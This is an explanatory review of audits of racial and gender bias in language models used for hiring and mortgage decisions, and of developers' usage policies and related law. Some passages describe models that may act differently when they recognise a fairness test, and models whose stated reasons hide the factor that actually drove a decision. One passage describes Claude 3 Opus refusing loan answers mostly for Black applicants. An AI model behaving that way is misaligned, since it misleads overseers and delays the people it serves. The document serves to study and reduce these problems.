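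A developer can learn almost nothing about real use from a transparent ranking test, because real applicants never send four identical CVs. Disguised sets are closer to a real employer's request, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant bias in those either. This is some evidence that the five models also behave fairly when they do not recognise a fairness test.

It does not settle the matter, because the researchers counted only answers that mentioned fairness or bias, and a model could have taken a disguised set for some other kind of test. They also asked the model after it had produced its ranking, which shows what it can recognise when asked but not what influenced the ranking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer comparing how often its model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in real use, and warns that a model may recognise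 a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that different measures of whether open models recognise tests barely agree.

More direct evidence that test-like wording changes models' behaviour comes from outside hiring. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, had six open models choose pronouns for people with physical attributes such as a moustache or long hair. When the prompt resembled a gender-bias test, the models used "they" more and "he" less. Small changes to prompts from earlier studies often changed or reversed the measured bias. Developers have reason to worry that test-like wording also affects how models choose job candidates, although that task is very different from choosing pronouns.

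### Bias that appeared when the prompt became realistic

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first ran a test like one a developer might use. They gave models real IT résumés, with names and pronouns changed to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fair hiring. The racial gaps in interview recommendations were close to zero.

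The researchers then added a company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its public careers page. Adding Meta's details produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Mistral Small, an open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. The anti-bias instructions were still in the prompt, and two of them expressly warned against favouring disadvantaged groups. Yet wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

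The gap was hard to predict from the prompt. It disappeared when the three commercial models had to give a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, but came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's text were responsible, but deleting them made little difference.

Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the name and pronouns changed, and its explanations never mentioned race or gender. It accepted "Tamika Williams" because her military experience was transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly military.

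Removing names does not fully solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks gave anonymous résumés an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White university (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. These institutions differ in more than race, but the result supports Derek Mobley's argument against Workday that software can infer race from a Morehouse degree. It also shows that such an inference can help an applicant.

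### Evidence from newer models

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) came closest to repeating this experiment. It used the same résumé data with seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and had the models explain their decisions. Five models favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, usually by 3 to 5 percentage points. The researchers call these figures lower bounds, but their procedure reports only effects that pass a strict statistical test, and this selection tends to exaggerate the reported effects.

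The models' answers seldom mentioned the characteristic that had changed the decision. Grok was a partial exception, with speculation about candidates' race in 67.5% of its answers in one comparison, against 6% for GPT-4.1. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may therefore catch biases in one model that it would miss in another.

The preference for women matches the audit by Gao and colleagues, in which every model from 2024 or later either favoured women or showed no clear gap. However, Arcuschin and colleagues did not compare simple prompts with realistic ones, so they confirmed the direction of the bias but not its cause. Nobody appears to have repeated that comparison on the newest models.

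### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove information about race and gender from a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text. They ran invented scenarios with White-sounding and Black-sounding names through the model, averaged the activations for each group and took the difference. After some rescaling, this gave a direction *u* that corresponds roughly to race. They then calculated *b*, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.

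While the model reads a résumé, the method replaces each activation *v* with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of *v* along the race direction. If White-sounding names average −2 on this scale and Black-sounding names average 4, the midpoint is 1, and the edit moves every activation to 1 on this scale and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did this for race and gender in every layer of the model.

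In tests on four open models, the edit usually cut the gaps to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5, even when a college was the only clue to race. The models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

As a side effect, the edit changed overall acceptance rates. With the realistic prompts, Gemma-3 12B accepted 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67.0% after it, while Mistral Small went from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias. That is hard to believe for Gemma, whose 13.5-point rise is larger than the bias itself. A fairness update could change how many people an employer interviews.

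Only someone who can alter the running model can use this method, such as the developer or the lender in situation D, who has downloaded the weights. An integrator that rents access to a model cannot use it. The edit covers only the characteristics for which somebody has found a direction, in this case Black or White and male or female. It would not stop a screener from marking down career breaks.

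### Why these results can all be true

The null result from Vohra and Ravikiran is consistent with Karvonen and Marks, who also found almost no bias with simple prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran never added a company description or told the models to be highly selective. They tested how five newer models respond to a short, plain request, and many employers will write longer ones.

The number of borderline candidates may explain some of the difference. In Karvonen and Marks's simple test, the four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, which left little room to favour anyone. With the realistic details they accepted 40% to 83%, so more decisions were presumably close enough for a name to change them. Vohra and Ravikiran's models shortlisted only 56% and still showed no gap, which counts against this explanation. But that audit used only twelve hiring profiles, and few of them may have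 been borderline.

Another possibility is that the newer models are less biased. Karvonen and Marks showed that context matters by changing the prompt while keeping the model the same, but they tested models from 2025 or earlier. A developer could check whether the effect persists by running the study's published code on its current model.

Where these studies found a preference in hiring, it mostly favoured Black candidates and women. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which supplied the profiles Vohra and Ravikiran reused, likewise found that names suggesting a White man got the lowest scores wherever the difference was significant, though the effects were small.

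An average across models can also hide an exception. Roy and colleagues report "little or no bias" in any of their four models and found no significant difference between groups of Indian surnames linked to caste. But their appendix lists 29 significant differences for Nemotron on names associated with American ethnic groups, and none for the other three models. For the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

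### What a test before release would need to cover

A developer should test several kinds of output, because a model's score for a candidate can change while its yes-or-no decision stays the same. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. If removing three required qualifications doesn't change the decision, changing the candidate's name is unlikely to change it either, and the model will pass a yes-or-no bias test.

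A different weakness of scores is that their meaning depends on the model. The cut-off that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73. An employer that interviews everyone above 60 could get a very different shortlist after the integrator switches models. Small differences in scores also matter most at the top of a list. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which studied 18 models using anonymous résumés, found that some models with small average gaps between groups still produced shortlists that were far from fair.

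Testing other outputs can produce different results again. When Keita and colleagues asked for job recommendations as well as salaries, the lists for men leaned only slightly towards management. The written recommendations described women as warmer and less assertive, largely by repeating words from the résumés.

Test prompts should vary as much as real ones do, with different companies, full job descriptions, strict and lenient selection, and the model's reasoning turned on and off. The résumés should include borderline candidates and demographic clues other than names. Tests that ask the model to rank candidates should shuffle their order and disguise the comparisons.

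The test itself also needs checking. Morla and colleagues admit that an early draft of their paper mistook noise for bias. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two identical runs. Even if names have no effect, that gap will on average be about 2.25 times the difference between two runs, because the range of six numbers tends to be wider than the difference between two. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made another mistake. One reworded prompt seemed to lower Black candidates' ratings by 0.32 points, but their schedule had assigned Black names to weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference almost disappeared.

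These tests are not very expensive. Four output formats, ten company descriptions, two levels of selectivity, and reasoning on or off make 160 combinations. Testing each combination on 5,000 matched pairs takes 1.6 million assessments, which would cost about $16,000 at the roughly $10 per 1,000 that Anzenberg and colleagues paid. Longer prompts would cost more, but the total would still be small for a company that trains frontier models.

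Even such a test covers only the combinations the developer thought of. Roy and colleagues argue that readiness for use must be judged for a whole configuration, and that changing the model, prompt, output format or screening rules can invalidate an earlier result. The developer can test the exact configuration in situation C, and the integrator can do so in situation B. A recruiter who types a new request into a chatbot every week has no fixed configuration to test, so the developer can only estimate how often plausible requests produce a bias and how large it is.

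## Mortgage audits and the problem of proxies

A test that changes only names cannot show how a model will respond to the rest of a loan application. If a lender removes the applicant's name and race, the address or university can still act as a proxy, a neutral-looking detail that carries information about a protected characteristic. In a November 2026 audit, a small language model denied 54.7% of one group of mortgage applications when the prompt described mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods, but only 34.0% of the same applications when it described mostly White ones. The audit used older models and an unusual prompt, and few lenders seem to let language models decide on loans. But the result depended heavily on which fields went into the prompt, and lenders choose those fields.

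### Race stated outright, then implied

For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024, revised August 2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022, which US lenders must report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, and made six versions of each, one for every combination of two races and three credit scores. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The prompt stated the applicant's race on a separate line.

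GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical finances, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. For approvals, labelling an applicant Black had about the same effect as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. The gaps were wider for riskier applicants. At a credit score of 654, a Black applicant with an average-sized loan would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years.

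The researchers repeated the test on eight models of different sizes and generations from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all available in April 2024. Every model suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, but the approval gaps varied. One small Llama model approved everybody. Claude 3 Opus had a larger approval gap than the less advanced Claude 3 Sonnet. Opus also failed to give a usable answer for about a quarter of the Black applicants and almost none of the white ones, often responding instead that race should not affect lending. In an automated process, such refusals could delay mainly Black applicants' loans, even though a developer might count them as good behaviour.

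Few lenders would put race in a prompt, so the researchers replaced it with proxies. They used names that over 80% of people in an earlier survey had associated with one race. In a separate test, they used the cities in each state with the largest and smallest Black shares of the population.

| Signal of race in the prompt | Approval gap (percentage points) | Interest-rate gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
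| Race stated | 8.5 | 35 |
| Name | 1.3 | 10 |
| City | 0.3, not significant | 6 |

The proxies had much smaller effects than the label. But a city is a weak clue to race, and in twelve states the Black share of the population differed by less than 5 percentage points between the two cities. A full address could reveal more about race.

Applicants' names may have less effect on newer models. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial differences in lending, although their test could have missed small ones. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of the White-named applicants and 27.13% of the Black-named ones, and its decisions differed in only 22 pairs. A test of that size would probably have detected a gap of 1.3 percentage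 points.

### Tracing race through a model's layers

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) examined models' internal workings as well as their answers. They gave five open models 197 simulated mortgage applications and asked for an interest rate. When the applications included a full financial profile, every model's average rate was higher for applicants labelled Black, by 5 to 32 basis points.

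The researchers then removed the applicant's race and named their university instead. It was either Howard, a historically Black university, or Brigham Young, whose students are almost all members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Howard graduates paid 1 to 16 basis points more. This is weaker evidence of racial bias, because the two universities' students differ in religion as well as race.

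To find where a model represents race, the researchers wrote pairs of sentences about loan applicants that were identical except that one used the word "Black" and the other "white". They recorded the model's activations at each layer and took the main direction in which the pairs differed as that layer's race direction. They could then measure how closely the activations for any other text lined up with it.

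In a Mistral model, the race signal was strongest in the last few layers when the task was to approve or deny a loan. When the task was to set an interest rate, the early layers also showed strong activity. The same measure peaked sharply at the names of the two universities and barely rose for the other words in the application. This suggests that the model treated the university as a sign of race.

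Cook and Kazinnik concluded that the bias is deeply embedded and warned that an instruction in the prompt may "mask bias without actually remediating it". They did not test an anti-bias instruction, so the warning rests on their analysis of the layers. Tripathy and Buckmann's results support only part of this warning. In Gemma, the difference between Black-named and White-named applications grew until the second-to-last layer, yet the decisions were almost identical. A model can therefore represent race without race affecting its decision. The decision is what matters to the applicant, but it is reasonable to worry that a different prompt could bring the bias back.

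Cook and Kazinnik's remedy was to add a multiple of the race direction to the model's activations. This cut the interest-rate gaps by about a third on average and by around 70% at best. They chose the multiple that worked best and reported its results on the same applications, which probably makes the method look better than it is. A bigger problem is that they adjusted only one race's applications at a time. A lender that copied them would have to know each applicant's race and treat applicants differently because of it, which is disparate treatment. Karvonen and Marks's edit for hiring models avoids this because it applies the same rule to everyone.

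### One application in two neighbourhoods

In the November 2026 audit, *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues changed the neighbourhood in home-loan applications and left out race and name. Lenders in five states had denied these applications in 2023, and all of them came from census tracts (small areas used for population statistics) that were at least half Black, at least half Hispanic or at least 30% Asian.

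For each application, they looked for a mostly White tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level, and they found matches for 8,373 applications. They ran both versions of each matched application through four open models with four prompts, for 267,936 evaluations.

The following pair uses invented figures but the study's actual fields:

| Field in the prompt | Original version | White-neighbourhood version |
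|---|---|---|
| Income | $95,000 | $95,000 |
| Loan amount | $420,000 | $420,000 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 44% | 44% |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 90% | 90% |
| Tract income, compared with the metropolitan area | 84% | 86% |
| Minority share of the tract's population | 88% | 21% |

The prompt also lists nine standard reasons for denial, such as debt-to-income ratio, credit history, collateral and "Other". If the model denies the original because of debt and collateral but approves the White-neighbourhood version, the pair counts as a denial for the minority neighbourhood only. The researchers then applied McNemar's test to these counts, as Gao and colleagues did for hiring.

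Now suppose the model denies both versions, citing debt and collateral for the original but only debt for the White-neighbourhood version. The decisions match, but the original gets an extra reason, even though the loan-to-value ratio is the same in both. The researchers also compared the model's reasons with the lender's, dividing the number of reasons that appear on both lists by the total number of distinct reasons across the two. If the lender had cited only debt, the original would score 1/2 and the White-neighbourhood version would score 1.

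The largest gap was for 373 applications from mostly Hispanic tracts in New York. Llama-3.1-8B denied about 204 of the originals but only 127 of the White-neighbourhood versions. It approved the originals at 69% of the rate for the others, which would fail the four-fifths check used in hiring.

The gap in denials, averaged over all states and groups, was 12.0 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 for Mistral-7B. A version of Llama that another company had fine-tuned for finance still had a gap of 8.8 points.

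### Different reasons for the same decision

Mistral would have passed an audit that checked only approvals. It denied 20.9% of the New York applications from Hispanic tracts, whether the prompt described a Hispanic neighbourhood or a White one. But when it denied both versions of an application, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the Hispanic neighbourhood and 2.56 for the White one. It cited "Other" in 51.3% of these denials for the Hispanic neighbourhood and 7.7% for the White one. These figures come from at most 78 pairs, so their exact values are uncertain, but Mistral had a significant gap of this kind in 11 of the 15 combinations of state and group.

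The finance model cited credit history for 52.6% of denials in Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% in the matched White neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no information about credit history.

These differences matter because a rejected borrower uses the reasons to decide what to fix before applying again. A borrower whose only reason is "Other" has nothing specific to fix or dispute. A lender that copied "Other" into a denial letter could also violate Regulation B, which requires specific reasons.

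The models' reasons also matched the lenders' poorly, with average scores between 0.21 and 0.40. Some mismatch was inevitable, since the lenders could consider credit histories and savings that the prompt left out. But the models don't seem to be simply copying lenders' habits. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that lenders gave collateral as a reason for denial less often for applicants of colour than for comparable White applicants, whereas the models gave it more often in minority neighbourhoods. Both lenders and models used "Other" more often for the minority group.

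### How far the neighbourhood result applies

Telling a model the minority share of an applicant's neighbourhood is close to telling it the applicant's race. A lender has no good reason to provide that figure, and one of the study's prompts says it is not a legitimate basis for a decision. An address or postcode would be a more realistic proxy, and its effect could be much smaller.

Neighbourhood income also changed slightly between the two versions, because the researchers matched it only to within 10%. They chose the closest available tract, so the income difference probably explains little of the gap. A test that changed only the minority share would settle the question.

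Lenders had already denied every application in the study, so a model that copied their decisions perfectly would have denied both versions of each one, leaving no gap. The gap the study found would probably be smaller among ordinary applicants, since many of them are clearly creditworthy and Bowen and colleagues found that race made less difference for stronger applications.

The prompt had no credit score either, because the public data do not include one. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. Cook and Kazinnik's results for Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest gap in the neighbourhood audit, give this some support. Its interest-rate gap was 59 basis points when their prompt contained only race and a credit score, but fell to 5 with a fuller financial profile. But the fuller profile widened the gap in two of their other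 models.

All four models in the neighbourhood audit were small and old by late 2026 standards. The researchers also put the prompts in a format that at least three of the models were not trained on. The audit is good evidence that a neighbourhood statistic can change a model's decision, but its 20.6-point gap is a poor estimate of the gap at a real lender using a current model.

### Why anti-bias instructions worked in one audit and not the other

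Bowen and colleagues found that putting the words "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question to GPT-4 Turbo eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap from 35 basis points to 14. An instruction to comply with fair-lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

Agarwal and colleagues had much less success with three longer instructions. The table shows the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points:

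| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Finance version of Llama | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Obey fair-lending law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as a fair-lending examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Bowen and colleagues gave the model an easier task, because their prompt stated the applicant's race and the model only had to ignore that line. They did not test the instruction with names or cities as proxies for race. When race is implied rather than stated, a general warning against bias helps only if the model connects the neighbourhood data with race.

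The instruction to ignore the neighbourhood did best, narrowing the gap in three of the four models. It also reduced the number of comparisons in which the models cited "Other" significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods, from 20 out of 60 to 15. The other two instructions raised that number to 35 and 29. Agarwal and colleagues are right that no instruction worked for every model, but their results suggest that naming the field to ignore works better than appealing to the law. With this instruction, however, Llama-3.1-8B began citing credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods.

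The models and the placement of the instructions may explain the rest of the conflict. GPT-4 Turbo was a leading commercial model that probably followed instructions better than models small enough to run on one graphics card. Bowen and colleagues put their instruction directly before each question, while Agarwal and colleagues put theirs in the system message, where the unfamiliar format may have weakened its effect. Nobody appears to have tried both sets of instructions on the same model, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

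A developer therefore can't promise that an instruction that worked in its own tests will work for a lender. Karvonen and Marks found the same problem in hiring, where anti-bias instructions failed once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. The lender has to test the instruction in its own prompt. It should also check the reasons for denial as well as the decisions.

### Comparison with existing underwriting software

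Mortgage lenders already use automated underwriting, and software that is not given an applicant's race still approves minority applicants less often. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2024), a working paper on the Philadelphia Fed's website, attributes this to lower credit scores and larger loans relative to home value. Measurable risk explained most of the racial gap in lenders' denial rates, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points. Risks that the researchers could not observe directly explained at least some of the remaining gap.

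That figure is not comparable with the 20.6-point gap in New York, which comes from denied applications only. Bowen and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using 1,000 approved loans with real credit scores. When the prompt gave no sign of race, GPT-4 Turbo suggested rates 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers on average. After the researchers accounted for credit score, debt and loan-to-value ratio, the gap was about 5 basis points and no longer significant. Real lenders showed a similar pattern, with a gap that fell from 15 basis points to about 3.

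When the researchers told the model the borrowers' real races, the gap grew to 68 points, and 43 points remained after the same adjustment. Yet Black and white borrowers had fallen behind on their payments at similar rates. Without race data, the model behaved much like the lenders, though its adjusted gap could be as large as about 15 points within the margin of error. Most of the unjustified gap appeared only when the prompt revealed race.

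### What lenders use language models for

There is little evidence that lenders let language models make credit decisions. *AI in mortgages* (Alba, 2026) cites a survey in which 38% of US mortgage lenders used AI or machine learning in 2024, up from 15% a year earlier. But Alba's examples are processing documents, answering customers' questions, detecting fraud and servicing loans, not approving or denying them. *Many Lenders Starting Slow With AI Adoption* (Ivey, 2025) reported that many lenders were hesitant to rely on AI for making new loans.

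European banks do use AI for credit scoring, but ECB Banking Supervision found in 2025 that they mainly used models based on decision trees, which sort borrowers through a series of yes-or-no splits. Its sample included only 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring, and it warned against generalising. Accuracy is one reason for the choice. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models usually predict credit risk less accurately than established models when the data come in tables.

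This may change. PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* reports that over half of the more than 150 people surveyed in the mortgage industry considered credit scoring analysis and AI-backed underwriting the most transformational technology available to them in 2026. This finding reflects their expectations, not their use of the technology. Finkelstein (2026), in *Wither AI*, explains that legal and regulatory accountability still depends on identifying a responsible person, which gives lenders a reason to keep someone involved.

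For now, language models are more likely to influence loans indirectly. National Mortgage News' *Mortgage brokers embrace AI but seek better tools, training* reports that 76.5% of brokers in a survey used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Brokers help borrowers apply but do not make the final credit decision. At a lender, a model might summarise an application or flag it as risky before an underwriter reads it. Cook and Kazinnik warn that even this could bias the underwriter's judgement.

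### What the lender controls

The lender chooses which fields go into the prompt. If it leaves out the neighbourhood's minority share, the model cannot react to that number, whatever bias it has. The lender also decides what happens after the model answers. If it rejects every application that Llama-3.1-8B denied, the 77 extra denials in New York become lost loans. If it sends those applications to an underwriter for review, the outcome depends on how much the underwriter trusts the model. None of the mortgage audits tested a human reviewer. A lender that asks for a risk score instead of a decision also sets the cut-off, which can widen or narrow the gap, as in hiring.

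In situation C, the developer can ask the lender about all of this. But Cook and Kazinnik expect banks to run open models on their own machines to protect customers' data. This would put the developer in situation D, where it sees neither the prompt nor the decisions. It could still test the model on loan applications with and without an address, a university or neighbourhood statistics, and publish which fields changed the results.

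## What developers do to prevent discriminatory uses

Developers try to prevent discrimination mainly by setting rules for their customers. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let businesses use their models in hiring and lending if a person oversees the decision. Their usage policies don't require businesses to check their results for bias, and developers can seldom tell whether a person oversaw a decision. Developers can also test a model for discrimination and train it to discriminate less before release, when they don't yet know who will use it or for what. Anthropic tried a method for such testing and training in 2023.

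### Testing a model on decisions nobody had given it yet

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked a language model to suggest decisions that people might one day hand over to such a model. They gave its suggestions back and asked for more, until they had 96. The model then wrote a short case for each decision, with blanks for the person's age, race and gender. Each case ended with a yes-or-no question, and "yes" was always the better outcome for the person.

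The researchers, who all worked at Anthropic, read the cases and kept 70. These covered decisions about mortgages, credit cards, job offers and parole, as well as going on a date and judging a figure-skating competition. In one case, the question was whether a firm should offer a job to an accountant with glowing references but little experience. The researchers filled the blanks in each case with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which produced 135 versions of each case, or 9,450 in all. In a second test, they used names instead of stating race and gender.

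The researchers ran the cases through Claude 2.0 and recorded the probability *p* it gave to "yes". They converted this to log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because plain probabilities can hide a preference. If a white man already has a 95% chance of a "yes", anyone else's chance can be at most 5 percentage points higher. A group's discrimination score is its log odds minus those of a 60-year-old white man. If his probability is 0.50, a score of +1 means the other group's probability is 0.73.

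Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and it disfavoured people over 60. The race effects and the non-binary effect were smaller when only a name indicated the person's race or gender. The researchers also rewrote the cases as bulleted lists, as emotional appeals, with typing errors, and with coded phrases such as "clean-cut all-American type". The effects changed in size but mostly kept the same direction.

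That consistency is the best argument for the method. If a model leans the same way in almost all of 70 invented decisions, its developer has some reason to expect the same in an untested decision, even one no customer has thought of yet. But the 70 cases were alike in ways that real uses are not. Each was a yes-or-no question, about a paragraph long, written by a language model. Claude never had to rank 40 full CVs, which an employer is likely to want. Karvonen and Marks later showed that adding a company description can create a gap that does not appear with a plain prompt.

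Tamkin and colleagues also tried adding instructions to the prompt. Two of the best told the model that considering protected characteristics was illegal, or that it should decide as if it had never seen them. They cut the average score to about 0.15, which would turn a probability of 0.50 into 0.54. The new decisions still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones, which matters because a model can remove any disparity by approving everybody. Later audits of hiring and lending found such instructions much less reliable.

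Salinas and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when they asked for numbers instead of yes or no. They collected 168,000 answers from GPT-4 to questions such as what salary to offer a new lawyer. Names associated with white men generally got the best results and those associated with Black women the worst. A relevant number in the prompt, such as the candidate's previous salary, removed most of the disparities, but other details sometimes widened them. (A previous salary may of course reflect earlier discrimination.)

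A developer doesn't know which details a customer will include in a prompt, so it can't tell in advance which of these effects will occur. Salinas and colleagues therefore wanted audits at deployment as well as during development. Anthropic's method suits audits during development, which have to cover many possible uses roughly, while audits at deployment need the customer's own prompt.

### What the companies' rules allow

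Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later and cover all its services. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) add stricter rules for individual accounts. The other two documents in the table are Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for its Llama 3 models.

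| Rules | Hiring and credit decisions | Human involvement | Applicant must be told about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Allowed with conditions | A qualified person reviews each recommendation | Yes |
| OpenAI, all services | Allowed with a condition | Human review | No |
| OpenAI, individual accounts | Banned | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Google | Allowed with a condition | Human supervision of harmful decisions | No |
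| Meta, Llama 3 | Allowed, but discrimination is banned | None required | No |

Anthropic's conditions cover screening, ranking, advancing and rejecting job candidates, as well as approving, refusing or pricing loans. The reviewer must have the training or experience to judge the recommendation and the authority to change it. An employer that uses Claude to choose ten interviewees from 1,000 applicants would need somebody to review the rejections as well as the selections. Google's term "supervision" is looser, because a manager who oversees the process without reading individual applications could claim to meet it.

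Anthropic has also widened its rules by removing an exemption for dealings between businesses. In 2025 it applied the conditions only where a model's output reached consumers, so the seller of a CV screener that showed its scores only to recruiters could have claimed the exemption.

The policy's conditions don't apply when the model carries out a fixed rule and "exercises no judgment about the individual". Judge Lin made a similar distinction in *Mobley* between Workday's tools and a spreadsheet. But a fixed rule can discriminate too. The power company in *Griggs* required a high-school education, and an employer could have Claude apply that rule without a reviewer. The policy would still require the employer to obey the law.

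Anthropic separately bans discriminatory practices based on protected attributes and names eight, including race and disability. Age is not listed, although the clearest disadvantage that Tamkin and colleagues found in Claude 2.0 was based on age. The list is illustrative, so the omission is probably an oversight rather than a loophole.

OpenAI's terms for personal ChatGPT accounts forbid using output about a person for decisions with a "legal or material impact" on that person, including employment and credit decisions. A small employer that pastes CVs into a personal account to help choose whom to hire therefore breaks the terms, even if it also reads every CV carefully. The terms do not cover business accounts or the API, through which integrators connect their software to a model. OpenAI's usage policies do cover these, and they require only human review for employment decisions. The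 policies also ban classifying people by their "personal traits", which might rule out some CV screening. But OpenAI probably did not mean to ban screening altogether, because it lists employment among the areas that need human review.

Google's documents also differ from one another. Its *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a set of medical models, bans automated decisions in employment and finance and does not mention supervision.

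Meta's Llama 3 policy bans discrimination in employment and credit but lets customers use the model to make decisions in both areas. The ban targets the harm directly, but a customer that doesn't test for bias, or tests badly, can break it without knowing.

### Whether human review prevents discrimination

Tamkin and colleagues concluded that putting a person in an advisory role "is not by itself a sufficient guardrail", because people tend to defer to computers, a tendency known as automation bias. Anthropic's current policy partly addresses this concern by giving the human reviewer authority over the result.

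A reviewer with full authority can still miss a bias, because each decision may look reasonable on its own, as Claude 4 Sonnet's did in the test by Karvonen and Marks. A gap of five percentage points shows up only when someone adds up the results for hundreds of applicants, and none of these policies requires customers to do that. Review is better at catching obvious errors, such as a model overlooking a qualification.

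Rejected applicants have no reason to complain about a model unless they are told it was involved, and complaints are one of the few ways a developer can learn of a bad result. However, Anthropic doesn't require the customer to name the model, so applicants may not know where to send a complaint.

### How the policies fit Colorado's law and the EU draft

xAI's pending legal challenge could still delay Colorado's new law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) points out. One of the law's two conditions for excluding a general chatbot is a policy that, in the wording the Colorado General Assembly adopted, "prohibits generated content to be used in a consequential decision".

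Only OpenAI's terms for individual accounts appear to meet this condition, because they ban the use outright and cover nearly everything on Colorado's list. The general policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't meet it because they allow the use if a person is involved, and Meta's Llama 3 policy doesn't restrict the use at all. If a policy fails the condition, the chatbot can count as decision-making technology when somebody uses it that way, but the failure doesn't itself make the developer liable.

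Anthropic's detailed conditions could even hurt it in a Colorado court. A developer can share liability for uses that it documented or intended, and an applicant's lawyer might argue that Anthropic documented candidate screening by publishing rules for how to do it. Anthropic could answer that a list of restrictions is not an endorsement, which seems the better reading. But a company concerned only with liability would ban the use outright and leave out the advice on human review.

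None of the policies appears to meet the condition in the European Commission's draft guidelines, which would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider's materials consistently exclude high-risk uses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all expect customers to use their products for employment and credit decisions, and a system is still high-risk if a human reviews its output. OpenAI's ban for individuals does not change this in the EU, where individuals have separate terms and the general usage policies still allow these decisions. Meta's Llama 3 policy does not exclude high-risk uses either, but it covers a model, and only a finished system can be high-risk.

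If the Commission adopts the draft unchanged, a company that responds with a flat ban will also have to drop its rules on human review and on informing applicants.

### Bias tests in model documentation

Developers usually publish test results in a new model's model card, also called a system card. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the card for a model released in August 2026, lists four main areas of testing: harmful content, risks from acting as an agent, privacy, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. Bias is not one of the four, and none involves decisions about job or loan applicants, though one card is weak evidence about the industry.

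The card does give figures for other risks, such as a test in which 28.4% of attacks on the model as an agent succeeded. Meta recommends that customers build their own tests for particular applications, which is sensible advice for a lender because it knows its borrowers better than Meta does. But without a published baseline, a lender that finds a disparity after fine-tuning must also test the original model to learn whether the bias came from that model or from its own loan records.

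### Training and refusals

Training is the only one of these measures that works in all four situations, because its effects are part of the model. If training reduces a model's preference for certain names, that change is present in the recruiter's chatbot, the undisclosed CV screener and the weights the lender downloads, although the lender's fine-tuning may bring the preference back.

Training can also create a bias. Tamkin and colleagues could only guess why Claude 2.0 favoured women and racial minorities. The people who rated its answers may have had different preferences from the average American voter, or the model may have generalised too far from examples meant to counteract racism and sexism. Gao and colleagues later suggested a similar explanation for newer models.

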